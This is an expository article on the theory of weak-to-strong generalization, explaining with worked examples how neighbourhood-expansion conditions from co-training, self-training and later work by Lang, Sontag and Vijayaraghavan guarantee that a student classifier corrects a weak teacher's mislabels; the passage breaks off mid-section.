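# How a student model can correct a weak teacher's labels: guarantees from neighbourhood expansion

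## Learning from a weaker teacher, and what counts as correcting it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or right or wrong for a proposed answer. Developers usually train classifiers on examples that people have labelled by hand. Hand labels cost money, and on some tasks nobody can supply them reliably, so developers often use a cheaper source instead, such as a few keyword rules or a smaller model. This source is called the teacher, and the model that learns from its labels is called the student. The teacher's labels, called weak labels or pseudolabels, are wrong for some inputs and may be missing for others.

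A student trained only to agree with its teacher often ends up more accurate than the teacher, even though its training also rewards copying the teacher's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave this effect its name. Working at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues used a small model teaching a large one as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels alone. They then measured the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as the same model trained on true labels. On standard language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot answers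 people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth.

Later results are just as uneven. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used GPT-2 as the teacher and the same training method on three question-answering datasets, and reports recoveries of 61, 27 and minus 11 per cent. The negative figure means that the student did worse than its teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a chat-preference task with small open models, the best hand-tuned method achieved a recovery of 23 per cent and the best method found by a team of AI agents achieved 97 per cent. But one of the agents' better methods gave no improvement beyond noise on a production model at Anthropic.

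A theory of the effect therefore has to allow for failure, and the one in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) does. The paper distinguishes two ways a student can outdo its teacher. The student can correctly label inputs that the teacher labelled wrongly (pseudolabel correction) and inputs that the teacher never labelled (coverage expansion). Pseudolabel correction is more puzzling, because the student was trained on the wrong labels for those inputs.

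### A teacher that knows two words

Lang and colleagues use the running example of a teacher that sorts film reviews by two words. The weak label is positive for reviews that contain "incredible" and negative for reviews that contain "horrible", and the teacher abstains on the rest. We assume that no review contains both words. The reviews that contain one of them make up the weakly labelled, or covered, set.

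Among the truly negative reviews in that set, one that complains of "a horrible script" gets the right weak label, and one that begins "incredible that anyone paid to see this" gets the wrong one. Within one true class, inputs with the right weak label are good points, and those with the wrong one are bad points. The teacher error, α, is the share of bad points in the class.

Lang and colleagues assume that α is above zero and below one half in every class. High overall accuracy is not enough to meet this condition. If nine reviews in ten are positive, a teacher that labels everything positive is right 90 per cent of the time, but its α in the negative class is 1. Treating each class separately also allows the guarantee to differ between classes. This matters here because the student that Lang and colleagues trained corrected its teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones.

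### Why the errors differ from random noise

The two-word teacher always gives the same review the same label, so its mistakes are not random. Each review also has a single true label. The teacher's label and the true label are therefore both fixed functions of the input, and they disagree on a fixed set of inputs, called the bad points.

Much of the theory of learning from wrong labels assumes that a random process corrupts the true labels. In the simplest version, class-conditional noise, every label of a given class flips with the same probability regardless of the input. Suppose there are two classes and the probability is 0.2 for both. No rule can predict the flips from the input, so the true rule agrees with the noisy labels most often, 80 per cent of the time. A student with enough data and a suitable range of rules to choose from will therefore find the true rule by fitting the noisy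 labels as well as it can.

With a fixed teacher, the same procedure leads to the teacher's own rule, because that rule agrees with the weak labels 100 per cent of the time. More data only pins it down more exactly. Lang and colleagues rule out class-conditional noise for this reason. They also doubt the looser models in which the chance of a flip varies with the input, since with a fixed teacher that chance is either 0 or 1 at every input. Burns and colleagues call their teachers' errors "instance-dependent", but they too contrast these errors, which have a pattern that a student may learn, with uniform noise.

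An assumption from earlier work on keyword rules doesn't help either. Ratner and colleagues (2016) assumed that, given the weak label, the rest of the input carries no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues observe that if this were so, training a student would bring no gain.

### Two students of the same teacher

Whether a student picks up the pattern depends partly on what it can represent. A bag-of-words classifier, for example, ignores word order, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. With these weights, the student reproduces every weak label, including the wrong ones, so its training error is as low as possible. But it has no basis for classifying a review that contains neither word.

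The other student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the experiments of Lang and colleagues, training never found a weighted sum of those numbers that reproduced the two-word rule exactly. Presumably it is harder to detect one particular word from an embedding of the whole text than to detect the text's general tone. This student can improve on the teacher where the teacher gave a label, and it does much better than guessing where the teacher gave none.

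The teacher, reviews and weak labels are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an error bound from Fu and colleagues (2020) that does not account for the student's representation or the details of its training. If the two classes are equally common and have the same α and coverage, the upper bound on the student's error on the covered reviews is 4α(1 − α). For α = 0.2, this is 0.64, which is more than three times the teacher's error and worse than random guessing.

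The student's training matters as well as its representation. The bag-of-words student copies the rule if nothing discourages this, but a penalty on large weights may lead it to a different solution. The length of training also matters. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy on the true labels rise and then fall before it had gone through its data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovered gap on language tasks, but identifying that point requires true labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a related pattern from experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

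The same dependence on the student appears when the labels are numbers, so a teacher's accuracy may be a poor predictor of its student's accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the large component of the teachers' error and so does not learn it. These results cover squared error and linear learners, and do not transfer directly to classification.

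### The accounting

For classification, counting the student's correct answers on bad and good points shows exactly what α does not determine. The corrected share b is the fraction of bad points that the student labels correctly, and the kept share g is the fraction of good points that it labels correctly. We also define two error rates over the weakly labelled inputs of one true class. The true error e is the share of these inputs on which the student disagrees with the true label. The weak error d is the share on which it disagrees with the weak label, and training reduces d. Pseudolabel correction means that e is below α.

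These probabilities are over the whole input distribution. Whether a low d on the training examples carries over to new inputs is a question of generalization, which arises for any classifier.

With only two labels, every input falls into one of four groups. The counts below are for an invented class of 1,000 weakly labelled negative reviews, of which 200 are bad points.

| Weak label | Student | Share of the class | Reviews | Counts towards |
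|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | (1 − α)g | 770 | neither error |
| right | wrong | (1 − α)(1 − g) | 30 | d and e |
| wrong | right | αb | 70 | d only |
| wrong | wrong | α(1 − b) | 130 | e only |

The last row is where the restriction to two labels comes in: if teacher and student are both wrong, they must have given the same label. Adding up the rows gives

d = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb

e = (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b)

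and subtracting the first line from the second gives the identity

**e = d + α − 2αb.**

In the example, α = 0.2, b = 70/200 = 0.35 and d = 0.1, so e = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.16. The student disagrees with 10 per cent of the weak labels, and its error is 16 per cent, compared with the teacher's 20 per cent.

With three or more labels, the student and teacher can give different wrong labels to a bad point. Such a point counts towards both d and e, so d is larger than the formula above gives, and the identity becomes an inequality, e ≤ d + α − 2αb. The inequality relies on a fact that Lang and colleagues prove, that the student disagrees with the weak labels on every good point it gets wrong and every bad point it gets right, and perhaps on others.

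The condition for correction follows from the expression for e. Taking α from both sides leaves e − α = (1 − α)(1 − g) − αb, so e is below α exactly when

αb > (1 − α)(1 − g).

The left side represents the bad points that the student corrects, and the right side represents the good points that it gets wrong. In the example, it corrects 70 and gets 30 wrong. The condition holds for any number of labels, because the true error doesn't depend on which wrong label the student gave.

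Because good points outnumber bad ones, a student that departed from the weak labels at the same rate on both would spoil more labels than it corrected and end up less accurate than its teacher. For the student to be more accurate than its teacher, b must exceed 1 − g by a factor of more than (1 − α)/α, which is 4 at α = 0.2. The student in the example meets this condition, with b = 0.35 and 1 − g = 0.0375, a ratio of about 9.

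Burns and colleagues measured empirical counterparts of these shares by recording how often student and teacher agreed on test inputs, separately where the teacher was right and where it was wrong. On two-label tasks, these agreement rates give g and 1 − b. (They pooled the classes, but the identity still holds.) Overall agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which puts d below α and therefore b below 1, so the students were copying some of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even against the weak label, and this lowered agreement mainly on the teacher's mistakes. In a few settings the student then matched the truth more often than it matched the teacher's labels, which by the identity requires b to be above one half.

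We cannot observe b without true labels, and α and d do not determine it. Suppose α is 0.2 and d is 0.1. If every disagreement repaired a wrong label, e would be 0.1, but if every one spoiled a correct label, b would be 0 and e would be 0.3, the largest value allowed by the naive bound, e ≤ d + α. That bound needs no assumption about the student, because a student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the weak label or where the weak label is itself wrong. But the bound never drops below α, so it cannot show that the student has corrected the teacher, however well the student fits the weak labels. If the fit is perfect, d = 0, which forces b = 0 and e = α, as with the bag-of-words student.

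A guarantee of correction needs a lower bound on b that comes from something other than the training error. If b is at least some b₀, then e ≤ d + α − 2αb₀, which is below α when d is below 2αb₀. The weak error d can never be less than αb, because every repair is itself a disagreement with the teacher. With the example's α and b, d must therefore be at least 0.07 and less than 0.14. In the theorems of Lang and colleagues, the lower bound on b comes from expansion, which requires good and bad points to have enough neighbours among each other. A student that treats neighbours alike then cannot both keep the correct labels and copy all the mistakes.

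## Where the expansion condition came from: co-training and self-training

The expansion condition began in work on co-training, a method for inputs that come with two separate descriptions, or views. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, where one task was to recognise the home pages of university courses. One view of a page is its text, and the other is the wording of the links to it from other pages. Blum and Mitchell assumed that each view on its own determines the correct label. Two classifiers, one for each view, can then train each other on unlabelled pages.

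### How one view cleans the other's labels

Their main theorem adds the strong assumption of conditional independence. This means that once we know a page's true label, knowing its text doesn't help us predict its links, or vice versa. Suppose that 20 per cent of all pages are course pages, and that a crude rule flags every page whose text contains "handouts". If the word appears on 10 per cent of pages, and 60 per cent of those are course pages, the rule misses 70 per cent of the course pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

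We now use the flags as labels to train a student whose only input is the links. The rule depends only on the text, so a student given the text could learn to look for "handouts". Our student can't learn this from the links, because we assume that the links to a course page follow the same distribution whether or not the page's text contains the word. For this student, the rule's mistakes are class-conditional noise, with a rate of 70 per cent for course pages and 5 per cent for the others.

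Blum and Mitchell proved that learning is possible even with a noise rate of 70 per cent, as long as the two noise rates add up to less than 1. In the example, we can relabel a random 39 per cent of the unflagged pages as course pages, which makes both rates about 42 per cent. The true rule then agrees with the labels more often than any other rule does. The two rates add up to less than 1 whenever a flagged page is more likely than the average page to be a course page. So a weak starting rule and enough unlabelled pages can give any desired accuracy, provided that an efficient algorithm can learn the link rule from noisy labels.

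Blum and Mitchell had found the independence assumption plausible because different people write a web page and the links to it, but they suggested that a consequence this strong counts against the assumption.

Their experiment is encouraging but does not test independence. They took 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22 per cent of them course pages, and started the two classifiers with only 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to the shared training set. Averaged over five random splits, the text classifier's error fell from 12.9 to 6.2 per cent, and the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1 to 5.0 per cent. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 per cent.

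The paper also contains an early version of the argument from neighbours. Blum and Mitchell represented the data as a graph with every possible text on the left, every possible set of links on the right, and a line joining the two for every page that can occur. Each view determines the label, so no line joins a positive text to negative links, and all pages in one connected part of the graph must have the same label. One labelled page therefore determines the label of every page in its part. The number of unlabelled pages needed to reveal the connections depends on where the graph is most weakly connected. If only lines of very low probability join two halves of a part, a sample may need to be very large to include one of them.

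### Expansion in place of independence

In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester later gave an error bound that justifies training the two classifiers to agree on unlabelled data, but they kept the independence assumption. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced that assumption with a much weaker condition on how the two views overlap.

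Their condition concerns only the positive class. Each classifier is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let S₁ be the set of first-view descriptions on which the first classifier is confident, and S₂ the corresponding set for the second view. The distribution of positive examples is ε-expanding if, for every choice of S₁ and S₂,

Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min{Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)}.

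The examples on the left are the useful ones, because one classifier can supply a label that the other lacks. Without them, co-training stops. In that sense the condition is close to necessary, though Balcan and colleagues point out that a few non-expanding pairs of sets would do no harm if the classifiers were unlikely to reach them.

The paper also defines a slightly stronger condition, left-right expansion, which is easier to picture. Suppose S₁ contains at most half of the positive examples, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the examples in S₁ are also in S₂. Right expansion requires S₂ to be larger than S₁, with Pr(S₂) ≥ (1 + ε) Pr(S₁). Left expansion is the same with the views exchanged. A distribution that satisfies both conditions with parameter ε also satisfies the first definition with parameter ε/(1 + ε), but the converse can fail.

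Independence is a much stronger assumption than left-right expansion. Under independence, S₂ makes up the same share of S₁ as it does of all positive examples. So if S₂ covers nearly all of S₁, it covers nearly all of the positive class, however small S₁ is, and co-training finishes after one round. Expansion by a factor of 1 + ε requires only a small gain each round. Balcan and colleagues describe a class with many clusters in each view, where each cluster in one view occurs together with only three clusters in the other. The views are far from independent, but if the clusters are well connected across views, a label can still spread from cluster to cluster until it reaches the whole class.

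The proof works the same way. In each round, the learner for each view receives, as positive examples, all the unlabelled examples on which at least one classifier is confident. It returns a new classifier that is confident on at least a share 1 − ε/8 of them. Suppose that ε = 0.2, that both classifiers are confident on 10 per cent of the positive examples, and that the share on which neither is confident is larger. By expansion, exactly one is confident on at least another 2 per cent, so at least one is confident on at least 12 per cent. Each new classifier misses at most 2.5 per cent of these examples, so both are confident on at least 95 per cent of them, or 11.4 per cent of the class. The share on which both are confident has grown by a factor of at least 1.14, which is more than 1 + ε/2 = 1.1. It continues to grow at this rate until it reaches about half of the class, after which a similar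 calculation shows that the remainder shrinks.

In exchange, the learners must never be confident and wrong. Some learners meet this requirement. For example, if the positive examples fill a rectangle in feature space, the smallest rectangle around the known positives can never extend outside the true one. A weak teacher fails the requirement from the start, and expansion alone does not protect against its errors, because connections that spread correct labels can also spread wrong ones.

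Balcan and colleagues simulated co-training on graphs with 5,000 clusters per class in each view, where 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of the links joined a positive cluster to a negative one. The confident set grew exponentially through the positive class and, after a delay, through the negative class. Overall accuracy rose and then fell.

### Expansion within a class

To deal with a teacher that makes mistakes, the theory has to use expansion against the wrong labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) found a way to do this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, first released in 2020. In self-training, the teacher is an earlier model, which may be as large as the student. In their analysis, the student learns both to fit the weak labels and to give the same label to slightly altered versions of an input.

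Wei and colleagues begin with a set of allowed transformations, such as cropping an image or changing it slightly. The versions of an input x are all the inputs that these transformations can produce from it. Two inputs are neighbours if they share a version, and the neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains all the neighbours of its members. The student is robust at x if it gives x and all its versions the same label, and ρ is the share of inputs at which it is not robust. If the student is robust at two neighbours, it gives them the same label, because each has the same label as the version they share.

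In one true class, with probabilities taken within the class, (a, c)-expansion requires that

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1} for every set V with P(V) ≤ a.

Every input is a neighbour of itself, so the inequality always holds with c = 1. If it holds with c greater than 1, no small set of inputs can be cut off from the rest of its class. The inequality includes a minimum with 1 because a neighbourhood can't contain more than the whole class.

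Wei and colleagues themselves point out the link to co-training. If we treat an input and a random neighbour as two views of the same example, their expansion condition is essentially the same as Balcan and colleagues' condition. These two views are highly correlated, so a proof that relied on independence would not apply.

### The denoising theorem

The theorem has conditions on the teacher, the data and the training objective. The teacher must mislabel less than a third of every class. If ā is its highest error rate in any class, every class must satisfy (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. The bound uses c = min{c̄, 1/ā}, because a set that makes up a fraction ā of a class can grow by a factor of at most 1/ā within that class. The quantity μ bounds the share of inputs whose true label changes under some allowed transformation. A small μ means that the classes are well separated.

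The student must minimise

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · d + 2c/(c − 1) · ρ − α,

where d is the weak error and α the teacher error, both now taken over all classes together. The first term rewards agreement with the teacher and the second penalises inconsistency. The last term is a constant and doesn't affect which student is best. Wei and colleagues prove that, for every possible classifier, this quantity is at least as large as the true error e. For the student that minimises it, they conclude that

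**e ≤ 2/(c − 1) · α + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.**

The last step evaluates the objective for the true labelling, which disagrees with the teacher on exactly a share α of inputs and fails to be robust on at most a share μ. These values give the right side of the bound. A student that minimises the objective achieves a value at least as low, and its error is no higher than that value. This assumes that the student can represent the true labelling.

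Suppose that the teacher error is 0.10 in every class and c = 6. The objective is then 1.4d + 2.4ρ − 0.10. The true labelling scores at most 0.14 + 2.4μ − 0.10, so the bound is

e ≤ 0.04 + 2.4μ.

If the true label were stable everywhere, the student would make at most 40 per cent as many mistakes as its teacher. The bound stays below the teacher's error as long as the true label is unstable on fewer than one input in forty (μ < 0.025).

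The same objective shows how inconsistent the student must be to copy the teacher. A perfect copy has d = 0 and e = 0.10. Since e cannot exceed 2.4ρ − 0.10, ρ must be at least 0.083. A student that reproduces every weak label must therefore classify versions of the same input differently for at least 8.3 per cent of inputs.

### The proof for a fully robust student

Wei and colleagues sketch the main argument for the case where the student is robust at every input and disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong, so ρ = 0 and d = α. We can follow the argument in one class of 1,000 reviews, with 100 bad points and c = 6.

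Let V be the set of bad points that the student also gets wrong, and suppose V contains 30 reviews. By expansion, their neighbourhood within the class contains at least 180 reviews. At most 100 of these are bad points, so at least 80 are good points. The student gives each of these good points the same wrong label as its neighbour in V. The teacher labelled them correctly, so the student disagrees with the teacher on at least these 80 points, as well as on the 70 bad points that it corrected. That makes at least 150 disagreements, but we assumed exactly 100, so V cannot contain 30 reviews.

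In general, expansion gives P(N(V)) ≥ c · P(V), and removing the bad points leaves a set of good points with probability at least c · P(V) − α. If P(V) were above α/(c − 1), these good points would have probability greater than P(V). Adding the corrected bad points, which have probability α − P(V), would bring the total probability of disagreement above α, which contradicts d = α. So P(V) is at most α/(c − 1), or 20 reviews in the example.

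This gives a lower bound on the corrected share b that could not be derived from the training error alone. V has probability α(1 − b), so b is at least 1 − 1/(c − 1), which is 0.8 when c = 6. The student's errors on good points are also limited, because at least α − P(V) of the disagreements fall on bad points, leaving at most P(V) for good points. The student's total error is therefore at most 2α/(c − 1), or 0.04.

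Part of this argument fails for a student that is not robust everywhere, because a good point next to V may get a different label from its neighbour. The full proof therefore treats inputs where the student is not robust much like disagreements, which is why the objective penalises both. The full proof also assumes less about the data than the theorem suggests. It requires only that each subset of the bad points above a certain size have good neighbours that outweigh it by a sufficient margin.

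### Why a teacher's labels call for a larger factor

The bound is lower than the teacher's error α only if c is above 3, because the shared mistakes can make up α/(c − 1) of the inputs and the spoiled good points can make up as much again. Since c is never more than 1/ā, the teacher's error must be below one third. Near that limit, the guaranteed improvement is small. With a teacher error of 0.30 in every class, c is at most 3.33, so the bound is at least 0.257 even with μ = 0.

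For a fully robust student, the proof's count is more cautious than necessary. It allows for up to 100 bad points in the neighbourhood of V, but the student must get those points wrong too, so they are already in V. With this correction, 30 shared mistakes would have at least 150 good neighbours instead of 80, and any factor above 2 would rule out shared mistakes. This argument fails if the student is inconsistent at some inputs.

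An expansion factor only slightly above 1 would not be enough, even for a fully robust student. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 reviews are all neighbours of one another and of no other reviews, that this block contains all 100 bad points and 50 good ones, and that the other 850 reviews are all neighbours of one another. Any set of up to 100 reviews then has a neighbourhood at least 1.5 times its size. A student that labels the whole block wrongly and the rest correctly is robust everywhere and disagrees with the teacher on only 50 reviews. A student that labels every review correctly is also robust everywhere but disagrees with the teacher on 100, so training favours the student that gets the block wrong.

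Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem about clustering, where the student has no teacher and must find the classes from unlabelled data. Any expansion factor above 1 is enough, but the condition must hold for larger sets, up to half of a class. This rules out the isolated block, which is less than half of its class and has a neighbourhood no larger than itself. Suppose the student splits a true class, and let U be the smaller part, counting only inputs at which the student is robust. The neighbourhood of U extends beyond it by at least (c − 1) · P(U), and the student cannot be robust at any of the neighbours outside U. So P(U) is at most ρ/(c − 1), and a fully robust student cannot split a class.

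No wrong labels pull the student away from this solution. The student minimises ρ but must use each label often enough, since otherwise it could give every input the same label. Its error is then at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). But clustering does not identify which class each cluster represents, so the guarantee holds only after someone has matched the clusters to the right classes.

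The theorem for a teacher's labels therefore requires a large expansion factor, but only for sets no larger than the teacher's worst error in any class, so it is not simply the more demanding of the two theorems. In Wei and colleagues' example with Gaussian classes, the neighbourhoods expand sets of up to half a class by a factor of 1.5, and tripling their radius is enough to expand sets of up to 16 per cent of a class by a factor of 6.

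### Letting the teacher supply only the name

The clustering theorem suggests a different use for a teacher. If robustness and expansion already group the examples of each class together, the teacher only needs to name each group. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for a student that must work on data unlike what its teacher has seen. In one example, the teacher has seen poodles eating dog food, and the student must also recognise Labradors eating meat as dogs.

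The data in their model fall into pieces, each with a single true label. Each piece contains some inputs from the source, where the teacher provides labels, and some from the target, where the teacher may be wrong about every input. On the source part of each piece, the teacher must give the true label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. The expansion condition applies within each piece, to sets that make up at most half of the piece, and requires only an expansion factor c greater than 1.

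Training also changes. Wei and colleagues weigh agreement with the teacher against inconsistency, but Cai and colleagues impose a hard limit: among the classifiers with ρ at most μ, the student is the one that disagrees least with the teacher on the source. As before, μ also bounds the share of inputs at which the true label is unstable, so the true labelling meets the limit. The bound on the target error is

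max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ,

where r limits how much more common a piece can be in the target than in the source.

This bound depends on the teacher's error only through γ. By expansion, a student within the limit gives nearly all of each piece the same label, and the exceptions make up at most max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ of the data. If the student chose a wrong label for a whole piece, it would disagree with the teacher there more often than the true label does, by at least γ, so such pieces can make up only a small part of the data. The teacher's labels decide each piece by something like a majority vote, so the student can label a piece correctly even if many of the teacher's labels there are wrong.

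The same method works when source and target are the same data, as they are when a student corrects its teacher. The factor 8r then becomes 4. With two labels and a teacher error of 0.10 in every piece, γ is 0.8, and the bound is 15μ for any c of at least 2. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the bound of Wei and colleagues was 0.04 + 2.4μ. The new bound is lower only if μ is below about 0.003, and it no longer guarantees any improvement on the teacher once μ reaches about 0.007. However, it also applies to much worse teachers. With a teacher error of 0.40, which the denoising theorem does not allow, the bound is 60μ, or 0.06 if μ is 0.001.

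The argument therefore needs a very small μ, which bounds the fraction of non-robust inputs for the student as well as for the true labels. An input counts as non-robust if even one of its versions gets a different label, however rare that version is. The literature calls this adversarial robustness, because an opponent searching the versions of a robust input would find none that changes the student's label. At μ = 0.001, such an opponent could succeed on at most one input in a thousand.

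The experiments of Cai and colleagues support the general approach more than this strict version of it. They used an image task in which the source and target contain different subclasses of the same 30 classes. A model trained only on the source was 56.7 per cent accurate on the target. Two established methods that train the model to represent source and target images similarly reached 61.0 and 64.0 per cent. FixMatch, which penalises different predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of an image, reached 72.6 per cent. But penalising differences on sampled alterations is a much weaker requirement than robustness to every allowed version. The comparison also does not show that the images satisfied the expansion condition.

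### What weak-to-strong learning took over

Lang and colleagues built their theory from parts of all this work. Their expansion condition resembles the left-right version from co-training because it relates sets in one group of inputs to their neighbours in another, but it does not need two views. The idea of using neighbours to correct the teacher's mistakes comes from the denoising theorem. The guarantee also applies separately to different parts of the data, an approach Cai and colleagues had also used.

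The earlier theorems did not fit in two respects. First, the denoising theorem assumes a label for every input, but the two-word teacher leaves some reviews unlabelled. To apply the theorem to all reviews, we have to count each unlabelled one as a mistake by the teacher. The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class, so the teacher must label more than two thirds of the reviews even if all its labels are right. If 10 per cent of its labels in each class are wrong, it must label more than 74 per cent. Applying the theorem only to the labelled reviews avoids this requirement, but then it guarantees nothing about the rest.

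The other difficulty is that the earlier theorems require too much robustness. The co-training theorems in effect assume perfectly robust students, and the theorems of Wei and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues require adversarial robustness at most inputs. Lang and colleagues point out that students often correct their teachers without being trained for adversarial robustness, so a theory of weak-to-strong learning has to work for a student that gives most inputs the same label as most, but not necessarily all, of their neighbours.

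## Expansion between wrongly and correctly labelled points

Wei and colleagues measured how far a set of inputs spreads within its whole class. The links that help a student correct its teacher, though, are those between inputs the teacher labelled wrongly (bad points) and inputs it labelled correctly (good points). Lang and colleagues therefore define expansion between two sets and apply it to the good and bad points of each class.

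### The definition

Take two sets of inputs, A and B. For a subset U of B, let N(U) be the set of all inputs that have at least one neighbour in U. The data distribution satisfies (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if

**P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B) for every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q.**

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that has a neighbour in U. The subsets U are taken from B, the second set of the pair, and their neighbours are counted in A, the first. An input in A counts once, however many neighbours it has in U.

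Suppose A contains 800 equally likely inputs, B contains 200, and c = 0.5. A subset of 100 inputs makes up half of B, so it must reach more than a quarter of A, which is more than 200 inputs.

The number q exempts small subsets of B from the expansion condition. Without it, the condition would fail for every positive c if even one input in B had no neighbour in A. With q = 0.05, subsets that make up at most 5 per cent of B may have no neighbours in A.

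The factor c has to be below 1, because the condition also applies to B as a whole, and B's neighbours cannot make up more than the whole of A. The factor in Wei and colleagues' theorem had to exceed 3, but it is on a different scale, because it compared two shares of the same class and applied only to small sets, which had room to grow. If α = 0.1, there are nine good points for every bad one, so a set of bad points that reaches an equal share of the good points has nine times as many good neighbours as members. In general, if the ratio between the shares is c, the ratio between the numbers of points is c(1 − α)/α.

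In co-training with conditionally independent views, the ratio is 1. Suppose that web pages with the same links count as neighbours, and that a student uses links alone to pick out a set of the good or bad points in a class. The set's neighbours on the other side make up exactly the same fraction of that side as the set does of its own, however small the set is. Lang and colleagues describe this case as c = 1 and q = 0. Strictly, the inequality in the definition allows only values of c below 1, but the proof of their main theorem also works with equality.

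### Bad-to-good expansion

In an invented example, a class has ten equally likely inputs. The teacher labels eight correctly (g1 to g8) and two wrongly (b1 and b2), so α = 0.2. The neighbours of b1 are g1, g2 and g3, and the neighbours of b2 are g4 and g5. The remaining points, g6, g7 and g8, have no neighbours except themselves.

Suppose a student repeats the teacher's mistake on b2 and is robust there, meaning that it gives b2 and all its neighbours the same label. It then mislabels g4 and g5, which the teacher labelled correctly. Copying the mistake avoids one disagreement with the weak labels but causes two others, so a student that has to give neighbours the same label fits the weak labels better if it corrects b2.

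Bad-to-good expansion extends this argument to sets of bad points. In the notation above, it is expansion on the pair (good points, bad points). Copying loses more than it gains if the good neighbours of the copied mistakes outnumber the mistakes. In terms of shares, c must be above α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 for this class. The threshold rises with the teacher's error, from 0.11 at α = 0.1 to 0.67 at α = 0.4.

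With only two bad points, there are three sets to check.

| Bad points in the set | Share of bad points | Good points reached | Share of good points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2 | 1/2 | g4, g5 | 2/8 | 0.5 |
| b1, b2 | 1 | g1 to g5 | 5/8 | 0.625 |
| b1 | 1/2 | g1, g2, g3 | 3/8 | 0.75 |

The smallest ratio at q = 0 is 0.5, and the set {b2} attains it. Since the inequality is strict, the class satisfies the condition for every c below 0.5 but not for c = 0.5. We can therefore still choose c well above the threshold of 0.25.

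### Good-to-bad expansion

The main correction theorem of Lang and colleagues uses the other direction, expansion on the pair (bad points, good points). If the student labels g1 correctly and is robust there, it gives b1 the same label. That label is correct because both points belong to the same true class, so the student has corrected the teacher's error on b1. The more bad neighbours such good points have, the more errors the student must correct.

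There are 255 non-empty sets of good points in the example, but only a few of them matter.

| Good points in the set | Share of good points | Bad points reached | Share of bad points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g6, g7, g8 | 3/8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| g1, g2, g3, g6, g7, g8 | 6/8 | b1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| g4 to g8 | 5/8 | b2 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| g1 to g8 | 1 | b1, b2 | 1 | 1 |

The set {g6, g7, g8} reaches no bad points, so the condition fails for every positive c unless q is large enough to exclude this set. The condition covers only sets that fill more than a fraction q of the good points, and this set fills 3/8 of them, so q = 3/8 is the smallest value that excludes it. Every remaining set has at least four members, so it includes at least one of g1 to g5 and reaches b1 or b2. The ratio is smallest for the largest set that reaches only one bad point, {g1, g2, g3, g6, g7, g8}, where it is (1/2)/(6/8)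 = 2/3. With q = 3/8, the class therefore satisfies the condition for every c below 2/3.

Increasing q can raise the smallest ratio and never lowers it. At q = 3/4, only sets of seven or eight good points remain. They all reach both bad points, so any c below 1 is allowed. But the theorem applies only if the inputs at which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust make up at most 1 − q − α of the class. This limit is 0.425 at q = 3/8 and 0.05 at q = 3/4. Correcting even one of the ten points means disagreeing with the teacher on a tenth of the class, so at q = 3/4 the theorem cannot apply to a student that corrects any of the teacher's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes the same trade-off, in which c can rise with q but the requirement on the student limits q.

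If bad-to-good expansion is large enough and the student stays within a limit on disagreement and inconsistency, the bad points where the student is wrong but robust make up at most a share q of all bad points. Good-to-bad expansion instead guarantees that the corrected share b is at least c times the share of good points where the student is correct and robust. Any positive c gives some correction in this direction, whereas bad-to-good expansion gives nothing unless c exceeds α/(1 − α). The difference mattered in the film-review experiment of Lang and colleagues, where the measured bad-to-good expansion for positive reviews fell short of that threshold.

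### Why many good neighbours are not enough

In their introduction, Lang and colleagues informally summarise expansion as bad points having many good neighbours. This conveys the general idea, but it neither implies the formal condition nor follows from it.

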